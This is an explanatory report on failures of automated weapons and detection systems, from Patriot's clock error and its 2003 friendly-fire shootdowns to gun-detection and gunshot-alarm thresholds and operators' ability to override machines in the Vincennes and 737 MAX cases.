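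These distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the last distance about 575 metres. Either shift is far too large for the system to track a Scud. Army officials told GAO that tracking fails once the gate has shifted by 50%, which happens after about 20 hours of running, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

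The same rounding error would have been harmless in the conditions Patriot's designers expected. They built the system for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and they assumed that a battery would run for only a few hours at one site before moving to avoid detection. After four hours, the gate would be about 9 metres off for a target at that speed. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries stayed in fixed positions and faced missiles that flew two and a half times as fast. Because the error grows in proportion to both target speed and running time, it was more than 60 times as large for a battery that had run for 100 hours against such a missile.

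The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their batteries, which American commanders had declined to do because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. On 11 February the Army's Patriot Project Office received Israeli data that showed a 20% shift after eight hours. It released corrected software five days later. But Army officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries continuously for eight hours, and they never worked out when the error would become disabling. They could have calculated this from the Israeli data. A shift of 20% in eight hours is 2.5% an hour, so it reaches 50% after 20 hours.

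On 21 February the office warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. In the meantime, the crew could have reset the clock to zero by restarting the system, which takes 60 to 90 seconds. A message telling every crew to restart after eight hours would probably have let the battery track the Scud. It is less certain that the battery would have hit it. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the two main documents behind a claimed 70% success rate against Scuds did not support that figure.

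### Hawley's warning

Hawley recalls that the Army nevertheless left the Gulf "very full of itself" about Patriot. There had been reports of near misses on friendly aircraft while Patriot was in automatic mode, but no crew had shot one down. In 1992, while working on a project for the Army's air defence school, Hawley urged the people who developed the system and its training to be careful with that mode, but did not persuade them. Hawley then wrote a paper that applied existing research on people and automation to air defence. Over the following years the Army reduced both its crews' experience and their training.

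After the shootdowns of 2003, a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told Hawley that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". This is probably too generous, since the 1992 version was never public and a paper about operators and automation could hardly have foreseen a faulty transponder or missing radio codes. Hawley claims more modestly that specialists in the field can predict what kinds of error a system will produce but are poor at predicting when errors will occur or how many there will be. A developer can still act on such a prediction, because most precautions depend on the kind of error rather than its timing.

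### The Tornado

The United States sent 40 Patriot batteries to the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, and its allies sent another 22, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). The Army expected heavy missile attacks, but in the first 30 days there were nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, which cites the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. Nearly everything flying above the batteries was friendly, whereas engineers had written Safeguard's logic for the opposite conditions.

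In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that as the Tornado began its descent at nearly 18,000 feet, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew's display showed such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

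The British board of inquiry named eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power loss that the cockpit did not show. The battery had not loaded the simpler, unencrypted codes that all coalition aircraft used, so it could not try them. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew less about the surrounding airspace. The Army had also trained the crew to react fast and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

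It is unclear how much of the decision to fire was the crew's. The Ministry of Defence describes them launching the missile, while Breaking Defense writes that Patriot batteries were then in automatic mode, which would have fired unless the crew stopped it within a minute. In both versions, they had little evidence apart from the computer's classification and the lack of a reply from the aircraft's broken transponder.

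### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had the crews put the launchers on standby. The computer could keep tracking targets, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. UPI (2003) reported that one of the pilots, Lieutenant Nathan White, had named American Patriots as a top concern in his last e-mail home. By Hawley's account, the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to radar interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that the batteries should prepare to fire. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the computer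 already had a target, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptors were of a new type, PAC-3, which searches for its target with its own radar on the final approach. There was no missile to find, and they hit White's jet and killed him.

The official summary is somewhat different. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command (CENTCOM) found that two batteries and the command centre had all mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and that each one's report made the others more confident. The Post wrote that the centre then ordered the launch. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary as saying that the centre ordered a battery "to launch status" and that two missiles were launched, which is closer to Hawley's version.

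CENTCOM did not explain why the radars were wrong. Theodore Postol, a missile expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested to MIT Technology Review that batteries placed close together had picked up one another's radar signals and produced false targets. This would fit a television reporter's account in the AI Incident Database. The reporter, who was embedded with a Patriot battery, said operators saw "spurious targets" that the system identified as ballistic missiles. If Postol is right, the same interference could have misled both batteries, so their agreement was weak evidence. Raytheon, which makes Patriot, replied that two of the main shortfalls, in identifying aircraft and in knowing what was in the sky, went beyond its system.

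### Why standby did not prevent it

A crew has to take its launchers off standby to defend itself, so standby stops preventing a launch whenever a threat appears on the screen, including a false one. The tactical director understood "ready" as a state of preparation, but with the computer in automatic mode, the same setting also allowed the system to fire. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure.

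The precaution also did not narrow the criteria that had led the system to classify a Tornado as a missile, and it did not remove false tracks, so anyone who took the second look would have seen the same incorrect information.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because the board found there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. CENTCOM announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

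### What the Army changed

Hawley writes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that American units made 11 Patriot engagements during the invasion of Iraq. Nine destroyed Iraqi ballistic missiles and two destroyed allied aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18%. Eleven engagements are too few to predict the rate in another war. The Defense Science Board called Patriot a "substantial success" in the same campaign, which is also defensible, because any of those nine missiles could have killed more people than the three who died in the two jets.

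The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, immediately responded to White's death by forbidding the batteries to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to get approval, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which lets launchers stay ready but requires an operator to consent to each engagement. It also added oversight to the chain of decisions before a launch, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. By about 2020, Brookings reports, the Army's manual allowed crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode. For ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews could choose the mode, and they typically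 chose automatic. The rule for aircraft alone would not have saved either jet, because the computer had classified both as missiles.

Hawley thought that much was still unfixed in 2017. Training was not much longer than before and still fell short of what research recommends for such a complex job. The Army moved people to other posts before they became proficient. In tests of new software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, particularly when something unexpected happened. An earlier study by Hawley's team for the Army had found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. But it traced the crews' errors to decisions that designers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years before.

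Responsibility for these failures is therefore hard to assign to one party. The Army chose to use automatic mode, kept training short and sent a battery into the field without its communications equipment. The designers had supplied a mode that did not suit the setting and classification criteria that were too broad for it. Hawley also blames the Pentagon's process for buying weapons, which fixes detailed requirements at the beginning and leaves most realistic testing until the end, when there is seldom time or money for a redesign.

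### Three checks for a developer

A developer can start by writing down what the design assumes about its surroundings, and then compare each assumption with the place where the customer will use the system. For Patriot, part of the list might have looked like this:

| Assumption | Conditions in the Gulf or Iraq | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A battery runs for a few hours at a time | More than 100 hours at Dhahran | The computer looked for the Scud in the wrong place |
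| In automatic mode, nearly every contact is hostile | Thousands of friendly flights for every missile attack | The computer could easily mistake a friend for a threat |
| Any of the world's anti-radiation missiles may appear | A narrower known threat from Iraq | A descending Tornado fitted the criteria |
| The crew has voice and data links to headquarters | The equipment was still in transit | The crew could not see the wider air picture |
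| Few other Patriot radars are nearby | 62 batteries in the campaign | Possibly, false missile tracks |

An entry is most useful if it states a limit and what to do when someone crosses it. An instruction to restart after eight hours would have helped the crew at Dhahran far more than a warning about very long run times. Better still, the software could have counted the hours and displayed the warning itself.

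Developers should next test the system outside those limits. After the Gulf War, the Army ran an endurance test on Patriot to look for other problems caused by long running times. An earlier test would have been cheap, since it needed only a computer left on for several days and an accurate clock to check it against. Tests with live missiles are much more expensive, which may be why there were so few. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* counted only four operational tests of PAC-3, in which two of seven interceptors destroyed their targets. Nobody can test every combination of conditions, but a developer can change the assumptions one at a time and then try the pairs that make each other worse, such as a fast target and a long running time. Some trials should also surprise the operators, since in Hawley's experience, unscripted events exposed the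 crews' weaknesses.

Intermediate modes are the third check. Patriot crews needed a mode between authorising every step and letting the computer engage targets on its own. When they lacked one, their commanders improvised it using the standby switch. Weapon Safe is a designed version of the same idea. Igor Cherepinsky, who led work on automated helicopters at Sikorsky, told Breaking Defense that his team had rejected the on/off model. Their computer stays active throughout a flight, takes over as many tasks as the pilot wants, and in a crisis returns only the tasks it assesses the pilot is ready to handle.

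More modes also make it easier to forget which one is active, and that mistake seems to have led to White's death. An intermediate mode is safer only if the display shows clearly what the next order will do and crews practise using the mode. Hawley's team was mildly surprised that each design change, including those meant to restore control to the operators, required further training. Hawley still favours a high level of automation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because people who try to approve each shot may be overwhelmed.

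### Three F-15s over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war against Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM announced the same day that Kuwaiti air defenses had shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Ground-based missiles were blamed at first, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). It was easy to suspect an automated battery because Kuwait had bought Patriots, which had shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

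About a day later, on 3 March, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the incident no longer considered ground fire the leading theory and suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested a heat-seeking missile with a fairly small warhead, fired from behind. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* adds that a single jet may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones.

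The inquiry appears not to have published an outcome. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that it was still unfinished in late September. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire but gives no cause. The theory about the Kuwaiti pilot therefore still rests mainly on unnamed sources.

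Fighter crews can make such mistakes. *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (CBS News, 2026) reported that an American pilot ejected on 4 December 2026 after what CENTCOM's preliminary assessment called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". If a Kuwaiti pilot did shoot down the F-15s, a control like Weapon Safe on a ground battery would have made no difference. Automation may still have contributed, for example if a ground radar gave the pilot a wrong identification or a transponder failed as the Tornado's did. The British summary of the Tornado inquiry took more than a year to appear, and a developer who acted on the first reports from Kuwait could spend as long correcting a missile battery that had not fired.

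## Setting alarm thresholds when real threats are rare

Real missiles were rare in the area monitored by the Patriot system that reported a nonexistent missile in 2003. Many civilian systems are built to detect something even rarer. A camera that scans for guns in a school records almost nothing but phones, umbrellas and empty hands, so even a very accurate one can raise mostly false alarms. Such a system scores each object and raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many false alarms people must deal with and how many real guns the camera will miss.

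### Why most alarms can be false

Three numbers determine how far to trust an alarm. Sensitivity is the share of real threats that set it off. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set it off. The base rate is the share of all examined cases that are real threats.

A hypothetical gun-detection system in a school counts one "view" each time a camera examines a person for a few seconds. One view in a million contains a real gun. The system detects 99% of guns and raises a false alarm in one of every 100,000 harmless views. In 100 million views, it would detect 99 of 100 guns and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of its roughly 1,099 alarms, or about 9%, would be real.

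This is an application of Bayes' rule. In words, the chance that an alarm is real equals the real alarms divided by all the alarms. With *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *b* for the base rate:

$$P(\text{gun} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)} = \frac{0.99 \times 0.000001}{0.99 \times 0.000001 + 0.00001 \times 0.999999} \approx 0.09$$

This system correctly raises no alarm for 99.999% of harmless views, yet ten out of eleven of its alarms are false. Both figures are accurate because the first is a share of all harmless views and the second is a share of alarms. A salesperson could truthfully quote the first, but the second better describes what a guard who answers the alarms would experience.

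The 9% changes a great deal with the threshold and the base rate. The sensitivities and false-alarm rates below are invented too, but they move together as they would in a real detector:

| Setting | Guns per million views | Sensitivity | False alarms per million views | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 99% | 10 | 9% |
| Looser threshold | 1 | 99.9% | 100 | 1% |
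| Stricter threshold | 1 | 90% | 1 | 47% |
| Very strict threshold | 1 | 70% | 0.1 | 88% |
| Original threshold, more guns | 10 | 99% | 10 | 50% |
| Original threshold, fewer guns | 0.1 | 99% | 10 | 1% |

The very strict threshold makes an alarm believable, but the system then misses 30 guns in every 100. The last two rows use the same detector as the first and change only the place. A vendor who measured the share of alarms that are real in one place therefore can't promise the same share in another. One gun per million views is probably far too high a rate for a school. In a district with 7,000 cameras, each making 1,000 views a day, it would mean seven visible guns every day.

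A second check can remove false alarms without missing so many real guns. Suppose a person reviews each flagged image, recognises 95% of the real guns and wrongly passes 5% of the false alarms. About 94 of the 99 real alarms get through, along with 50 of the 1,000 false ones, so 65% of the remaining alarms are real. This works only if the person's mistakes are independent of the machine's. A reviewer who sees the same blurred frame may be fooled by the same reflection. If the reviewer passed half of the false alarms, only 16% of the remaining alarms would be real.

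### Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, while waiting for a ride home after football practice. Omnilert software that searches the district's security camera footage for guns flagged him. Police officers arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed him.

Two groups of people had reviewed the alert before then. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, explains that Omnilert's own monitoring staff look at alerts above a set threshold and forward some to the schools, where safety officials decide whether to involve the police. The monitoring staff forwarded this one. The district's account, Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), gives the rest of the timeline:

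| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

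The officials with the authority to decide therefore made the right decision within two minutes, but the principal, who had also seen the alert, missed the cancellation. The district sent alerts to principals and other staff "for awareness purposes", although they had no part in the decision, according to a report by Maryland's Inspector General for Education quoted in the Banner. The principal opened the alert from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. Investigators noted that zooming in on a phone could lead a user to overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed that message only after talking to police who had already cleared the grounds.

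By then the warning was also no longer presented as uncertain. Safety officials had received an image to review, but the first officer was responding to a report of a person with a weapon. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the Inspector General warned that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. The Inspector General recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts (15 had received this one, ten of them in the police department), that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and that school executives and police train twice a year. Investigators could not verify the district's claim that it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, because the district produced no attendance logs.

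Allen and three other students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026. Their complaint, quoted in Griffith's *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (2026), accuses the schools of having "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" and alleges that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false. Matthews points out that the Inspector General's finding was narrower. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software first flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts it then forwarded required a call to the police. Some of the other forwarded alerts showed replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all of them were mistakes. Still, the two figures together imply that fewer than one in 2,500 of the original flags needed police.

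The complaint also alleges that the software gave a 90% probability that Allen had a gun. If that were a true probability in these schools, nine out of ten alerts with that score would show a gun. This is hard to reconcile with the Inspector General's figures unless scores that high were very rare. A detector's score often reflects how closely an image resembles the guns in its training data, and the developer has to adjust it for the base rate before it can be read as the chance of a gun.

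The Inspector General found no sign of racial bias in the software, which assesses objects and does not consider a person's race. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes bias played a part. He asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if Allen and his teammates had been white, which an examination of the software can't answer.

Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed, by detecting a possible threat and forwarding it to people for review. But the messages that made the cancellation easy to miss were also part of the design. A stricter threshold might have spared Allen, but it would also have made the system miss more guns. In another lawsuit, a student wounded in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 alleges that Omnilert's software was running and failed to spot the handgun, though no court has established that. If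 the cancellation had covered the image on the principal's phone, it would probably have prevented the arrest at Kenwood without making the system miss any guns.

### What the gunshot audits counted

False alarms from gunshot detectors are harder to identify, because there is no picture to check afterwards. ShotSpotter, the best-known system, uses microphones across a city to pick up bangs and calculate where they came from. An employee of its maker, SoundThinking, listens to each suspicious sound and decides whether to alert the police. Officers then search the area for evidence. If they find none, the sound may have been a firework, or someone may have fired a gun and left.

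*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) covers all 50,176 alerts that police responded to between January 2020 and May 2021. City records gave an outcome for 41,830 of them. The office counted an alert as linked to gun crime if officers filed a criminal report whose main charge probably involved a gun. It found 4,556 such alerts, or 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome and 9.1% of the total. The definition was generous in one respect, since it included every homicide, and some homicides don't involve guns. The office also found evidence that frequent alerts had changed how some officers perceived and treated people in the areas concerned.

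The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024) examined eight months from 2022 and 2023. Its definition of a confirmed shooting was broader than Chicago's, requiring any one of a gun, ballistic evidence, video, a witness, a victim, an arrest or a 911 call reporting a shooting. Even so, police confirmed only 8% to 20% of the alerts, depending on the month. Of the 940 alerts they responded to in June 2023, they confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded (firecrackers, for example), and could not settle the other 771. Officers spent about 427 hours on the alerts they did not confirm.

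SoundThinking rejects the inference that the remaining alerts were false. Its *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* argues that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire, with a recording, a time and a place. Shooters can pick up their casings, and witnesses can leave or refuse to talk. Citing Edgeworth Analytics, the company claims that only 0.5% of its alerts across all customers were false over four years. New York's police department said its own figures leave out shootings that detectives confirm later, though it does not track how many.

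The objection is sound, because an unconfirmed alert is not a proven false alarm, but it does not establish the company's 0.5% figure. If that rate held in Chicago, about 200 of the 41,830 alerts with a recorded outcome were false, and about 37,000 were gunfire that led to no report of a gun crime. The records neither rule this out nor support it. In New York, officers judged 5% of the June alerts unfounded, rather than merely unconfirmed. That is ten times the company's figure, though for only one month in one city. The real share of false alerts that month could lie almost anywhere between 5% and 87%.

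Evidence that people often fail to report gunfire would support the company. The Chicago office cites a Brookings study in which only 12.4% of shooting incidents in Washington led to a 911 call. But that study used ShotSpotter data, so any false alerts would make residents look less likely to report gunfire than they are. The New York audit is more useful. It found no matching 911 call for 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings in June (27%). The share is probably higher for gunfire in general, since a 911 call was one of the ways an alert could be confirmed.

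The New York contract made the disagreement worse. It required ShotSpotter to score at least 90% on this formula:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{alerts sent}}{\text{alerts sent} + \text{shootings not detected} + \text{shootings dismissed as noise}}$$

This measure counts false alarms as successes. In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts, failed to detect 25 shootings and dismissed 5 more, for a score of 78%. If it had sent another 200 alerts when there was no gunfire, it would have scored 91% and met the target. There is no suggestion that the company did this, but such a contract gives a vendor good reason to loosen its threshold. The New York City Comptroller's office objected in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* that the contract gave the company an incentive to over-report and no penalty for false alerts.

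### Response times and lives

The strongest case for accepting many false alerts is that a quick response can save someone who is bleeding. In June 2023, New York police arrived 1 minute 38 seconds sooner after a ShotSpotter alert than after a 911 call about shots outdoors (3 minutes 50 seconds versus 5 minutes 28 seconds). The department thinks the true advantage is larger because people hesitate before they call. But ShotSpotter took 43 seconds on average to send an alert, so the advantage is larger only if people take longer than that to call.

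Results elsewhere conflict. The criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues evaluated ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City using more than 15 years of data. Northeastern University's *ShotSpotter improves detection and response to gunfire, but doesn't reduce crime* reports that police detected gunfire and arrived sooner, but public safety did not improve. Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago* adds that the research showed little effect on gun violence or on the share of cases police solved. In Detroit, researchers found no meaningful effect on response times, according to a University of Michigan brief (2026).

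Chicago switched its sensors off in September 2024. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* found that, in areas that lost their sensors, police then reached the most urgent emergencies not involving gunshots an average of 4.2 minutes sooner than before. This fits the idea that ShotSpotter alerts had kept officers from other calls. SoundThinking replied in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that a before-and-after comparison cannot show cause and that it leaves out unreported gunfire. The first objection is fair, since staffing or the number of calls could have changed at the same time, but the second does not address what happened to the other emergencies.

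The newest study is more favourable to the company. *Study: ShotSpotter may have saved 49 lives a year in Chicago* (Hecke, 2026) describes a November working paper by six researchers at the University of Chicago, Duke and Clemson. They found that, among more than 41,000 people shot in Chicago between 2010 and September 2024, those in areas with sensors were less likely to die than those in nearby areas without them. The difference could amount to 49 fewer deaths a year. The system cost about 9 million dollars a year.

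This approach avoids the dispute about unconfirmed alerts because everyone in the sample had been shot. The researchers caution that they have not proved the system saved lives. Such a comparison also has to rule out the possibility that the sensors led police to lightly wounded people who would otherwise have gone unrecorded, since counting them would lower the death rate without saving anyone. Vital City cites a study in Camden, New Jersey, by Anna Goldenberg and colleagues, which found that ambulances arrived faster after ShotSpotter alerts but mortality did not change.

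Chicago's police answered about 35,000 alerts a year in 2020 and 2021. If the estimate of 49 lives saved a year is right, that would be one life saved for roughly every 720 alerts. Many people would accept hundreds of fruitless searches to save a life, provided the searches themselves did little harm.

### A procedure for choosing a threshold

A developer and a customer can start by estimating the base rate on site. The estimate will be rough for a rare threat, but even an absence of cases puts an upper limit on it. If no gun appeared in 100 million views from a district's cameras, the base rate is, with 95% confidence, at most about three in 100 million (3 divided by the number of views). With the invented detector above, at most 0.3% of alarms would then be real. The district should also list what will set off false alarms there, such as drama props or a cadet corps's dummy rifles.

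Next they should put a price on both kinds of error. Let *F* be the cost of responding to a false alarm and *M* the cost of failing to respond to a real one. A response is worthwhile if the chance *p* that the alarm is real satisfies:

$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

Suppose an armed response to a false alarm costs €10,000 on average, counting officers' time, the distress of people held at gunpoint and a small chance that someone gets shot. Suppose also that failing to respond to a real gun carries a 10% chance of a death, which at €3 million per death is an expected cost of €300,000. The break-even point is then about 3%, so police should respond to an alarm with a 9% chance of being real, but not to one with a 1% chance. These estimates are debatable, and people who live near the cameras may set *F* much higher than the police do, but writing the estimates down at least makes the disagreement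 visible. The contract should then penalise both false alarms and missed guns, unlike New York's.

The system should run silently before anyone acts on its alarms. It records its alerts, a small team labels them, and nobody sends police because of an alert alone. If a reviewer sees an actual gun, they call the police as any witness would. With ten false alarms per million views, 10 million views would yield about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20% either way. A large district could collect that many views in two days, but it should continue for months because winter coats, evening light and Halloween costumes may all change the rate.

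Hardly any guns will appear during a silent trial, so testers have to stage them to measure sensitivity. While the school is closed, police officers could carry unloaded guns past the cameras at different distances and in poor light. If the system detects 95 of 100, its true sensitivity under those conditions is probably between 89% and 98%. For a gunshot detector, police could fire into bullet traps at recorded times and places, and set off fireworks for comparison. Chicago may have a chance to try this. CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* reports that the city is revising its plan to test the technology, more than two years after it stopped using ShotSpotter.

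The developer and customer must also decide what an unconfirmed alert may trigger. The break-even calculation compares sending police with doing nothing, but there are less drastic options in between, such as having a reviewer look at the image or a member of staff check the live camera. If neither check rules out a gun and police go, the dispatcher should tell them that the alert came from a camera and that nobody has seen a gun. Only people with a task should receive the first alert, and a cancellation should replace the image on every device that showed it. At Kenwood, the precinct could also have asked the safety office for the status of the alert before sending anyone. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, whatever the threshold.

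Finally, the customer should publish how many alerts were confirmed, how many were shown to be false and how many remain unresolved, so that neither the vendor nor its critics can count the unresolved cases in their favor. The New York City Comptroller asked the police to publish the number of alerts, the share confirmed, the shootings missed, the hours spent and the response times. The department replied that people unfamiliar with the data could misinterpret it. Cities without such figures still have to decide whether to keep paying. Phoenix renewed its gunshot-detection contract in December 2026, although *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that there is limited data to show that the technology is effective.

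## Giving operators a real chance to stop the system

At Kenwood High School, the people who reviewed the gun alert cancelled it within two minutes. They could look at the image themselves, they did not have to answer within seconds, and they had the authority to decide. People who supervise weapons and aircraft often have much less time, information or authority. To stop an automatic system from making a mistake, an operator needs time to notice the mistake and act, some information from outside the system, authority to overrule it, and practice in doing so.

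Authority is the easiest of these to give operators, because it may take only a button. The guard at the fuel depot had a button, but saw the worker only through the drone's own camera, had perhaps two seconds to react, and had probably never practiced what to do about a person on a storage tank.

### Why people defer to machines

Automation bias, which Hawley's team found among Patriot crews, can lead people to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm, or to do the wrong thing because the machine advised it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe both errors in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Knowing the machine well does not prevent these errors. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot driving system and admitted in an e-mail that he had missed motorway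 exits while absorbed in messages and calls.

American road-safety regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part, and concluded that Autopilot's design did too little to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts through a software update. Kahn and colleagues could not yet tell whether the update worked, and the regulators opened a new investigation four months after the recall.

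Carelessness only partly explains why operators defer to machines, because deferring to a reliable machine is often sensible. Suppose a machine classifies aircraft correctly 99.9% of the time, while an operator working separately is right 98% of the time. In 100,000 cases, only the machine will be wrong about 98 times, and only the operator will be wrong about 2,000 times. When they disagree, the machine is therefore right about 95% of the time. Without further information, the operator's best choice is always to defer, but this lets through every error the machine makes. To do better, the operator needs information about the particular case that the machine has not used, such as an airline timetable.

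Long periods of watching an automated system also leave people out of practice. In 2009, ice on Air France Flight 447 caused inconsistent speed readings over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The crew then put the aircraft into a stall. Automation had made stalls so rare that the crew had little experience of them. Kahn and colleagues add that the aircraft gave so many warnings at once that the pilots struggled to work out what was happening.

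### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz, inside Iranian waters. There had been intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit USS Stark only 14 months earlier. The crew saw an aircraft approaching on their radar and took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. About four minutes after it appeared, they decided to fire. Two missiles destroyed the aircraft, which was an Iranian airliner, and killed all 290 people on board.

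The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft, helps classify them and can launch missiles by itself. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding writes that the official investigation found Aegis had given the crew accurate data showing the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off. The crew reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacker might. Kahn and colleagues make the stronger claim that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian.

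The display made the altitude data easy to misread because it showed how high an aircraft was but not whether it was rising or falling. To find out, operators had to compare readings from different moments in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at Aegis's main contractor, RCA, had served on ships with earlier versions of such a system during the Vietnam War. In the 1970s he pressed for an indicator of the rate of climb or descent, and he recalls screaming at a superior about it, but RCA left it out.

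Aegis may also have changed the airliner's track number, which identified it on the radar. Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway later reconstructed how the computer probably changed the number from 4474 to 4131, which another American ship had entered, and reused 4474 for an American aircraft landing on a carrier far away. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have been told about the American aircraft, which was descending. Alternatively, someone may have read out the decreasing distance to the airliner as its altitude.

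Either explanation could be true even if the operators were honest and the computer worked as its programmers intended. The crew had more time than many air defenders get and full authority to hold fire. But they lacked an easy way to check the claim that the aircraft was descending, and they had little practice with Aegis under stress. Ding cites a *Newsweek* report that one of the officers who directed the ship's weapons was uncomfortable with computers and used the screen for sticky notes.

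The crew believed something that the machine's data contradicted, so it would be misleading to call this a plain case of automation bias. The Navy's investigators thought stress had led the crew to fit the evidence to the attack they expected. Later researchers put more weight on the amount of information and the awkward displays.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to its 737 MAX airliner to keep the nose from pitching up too far, which can make the wings lose lift. If a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so one faulty sensor could activate it in normal flight. The pilots could counter it with a switch, but if the false reading continued, MCAS activated again a few seconds later.

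Boeing's new MCAS software activated wrongly on three flights. Two of them crashed, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The pilots on all three flights could in principle have overridden the software. But Kahn and colleagues point out that Boeing had not explained it well to pilots, which may have violated the company's own principle of designing for the training and experience pilots already had.

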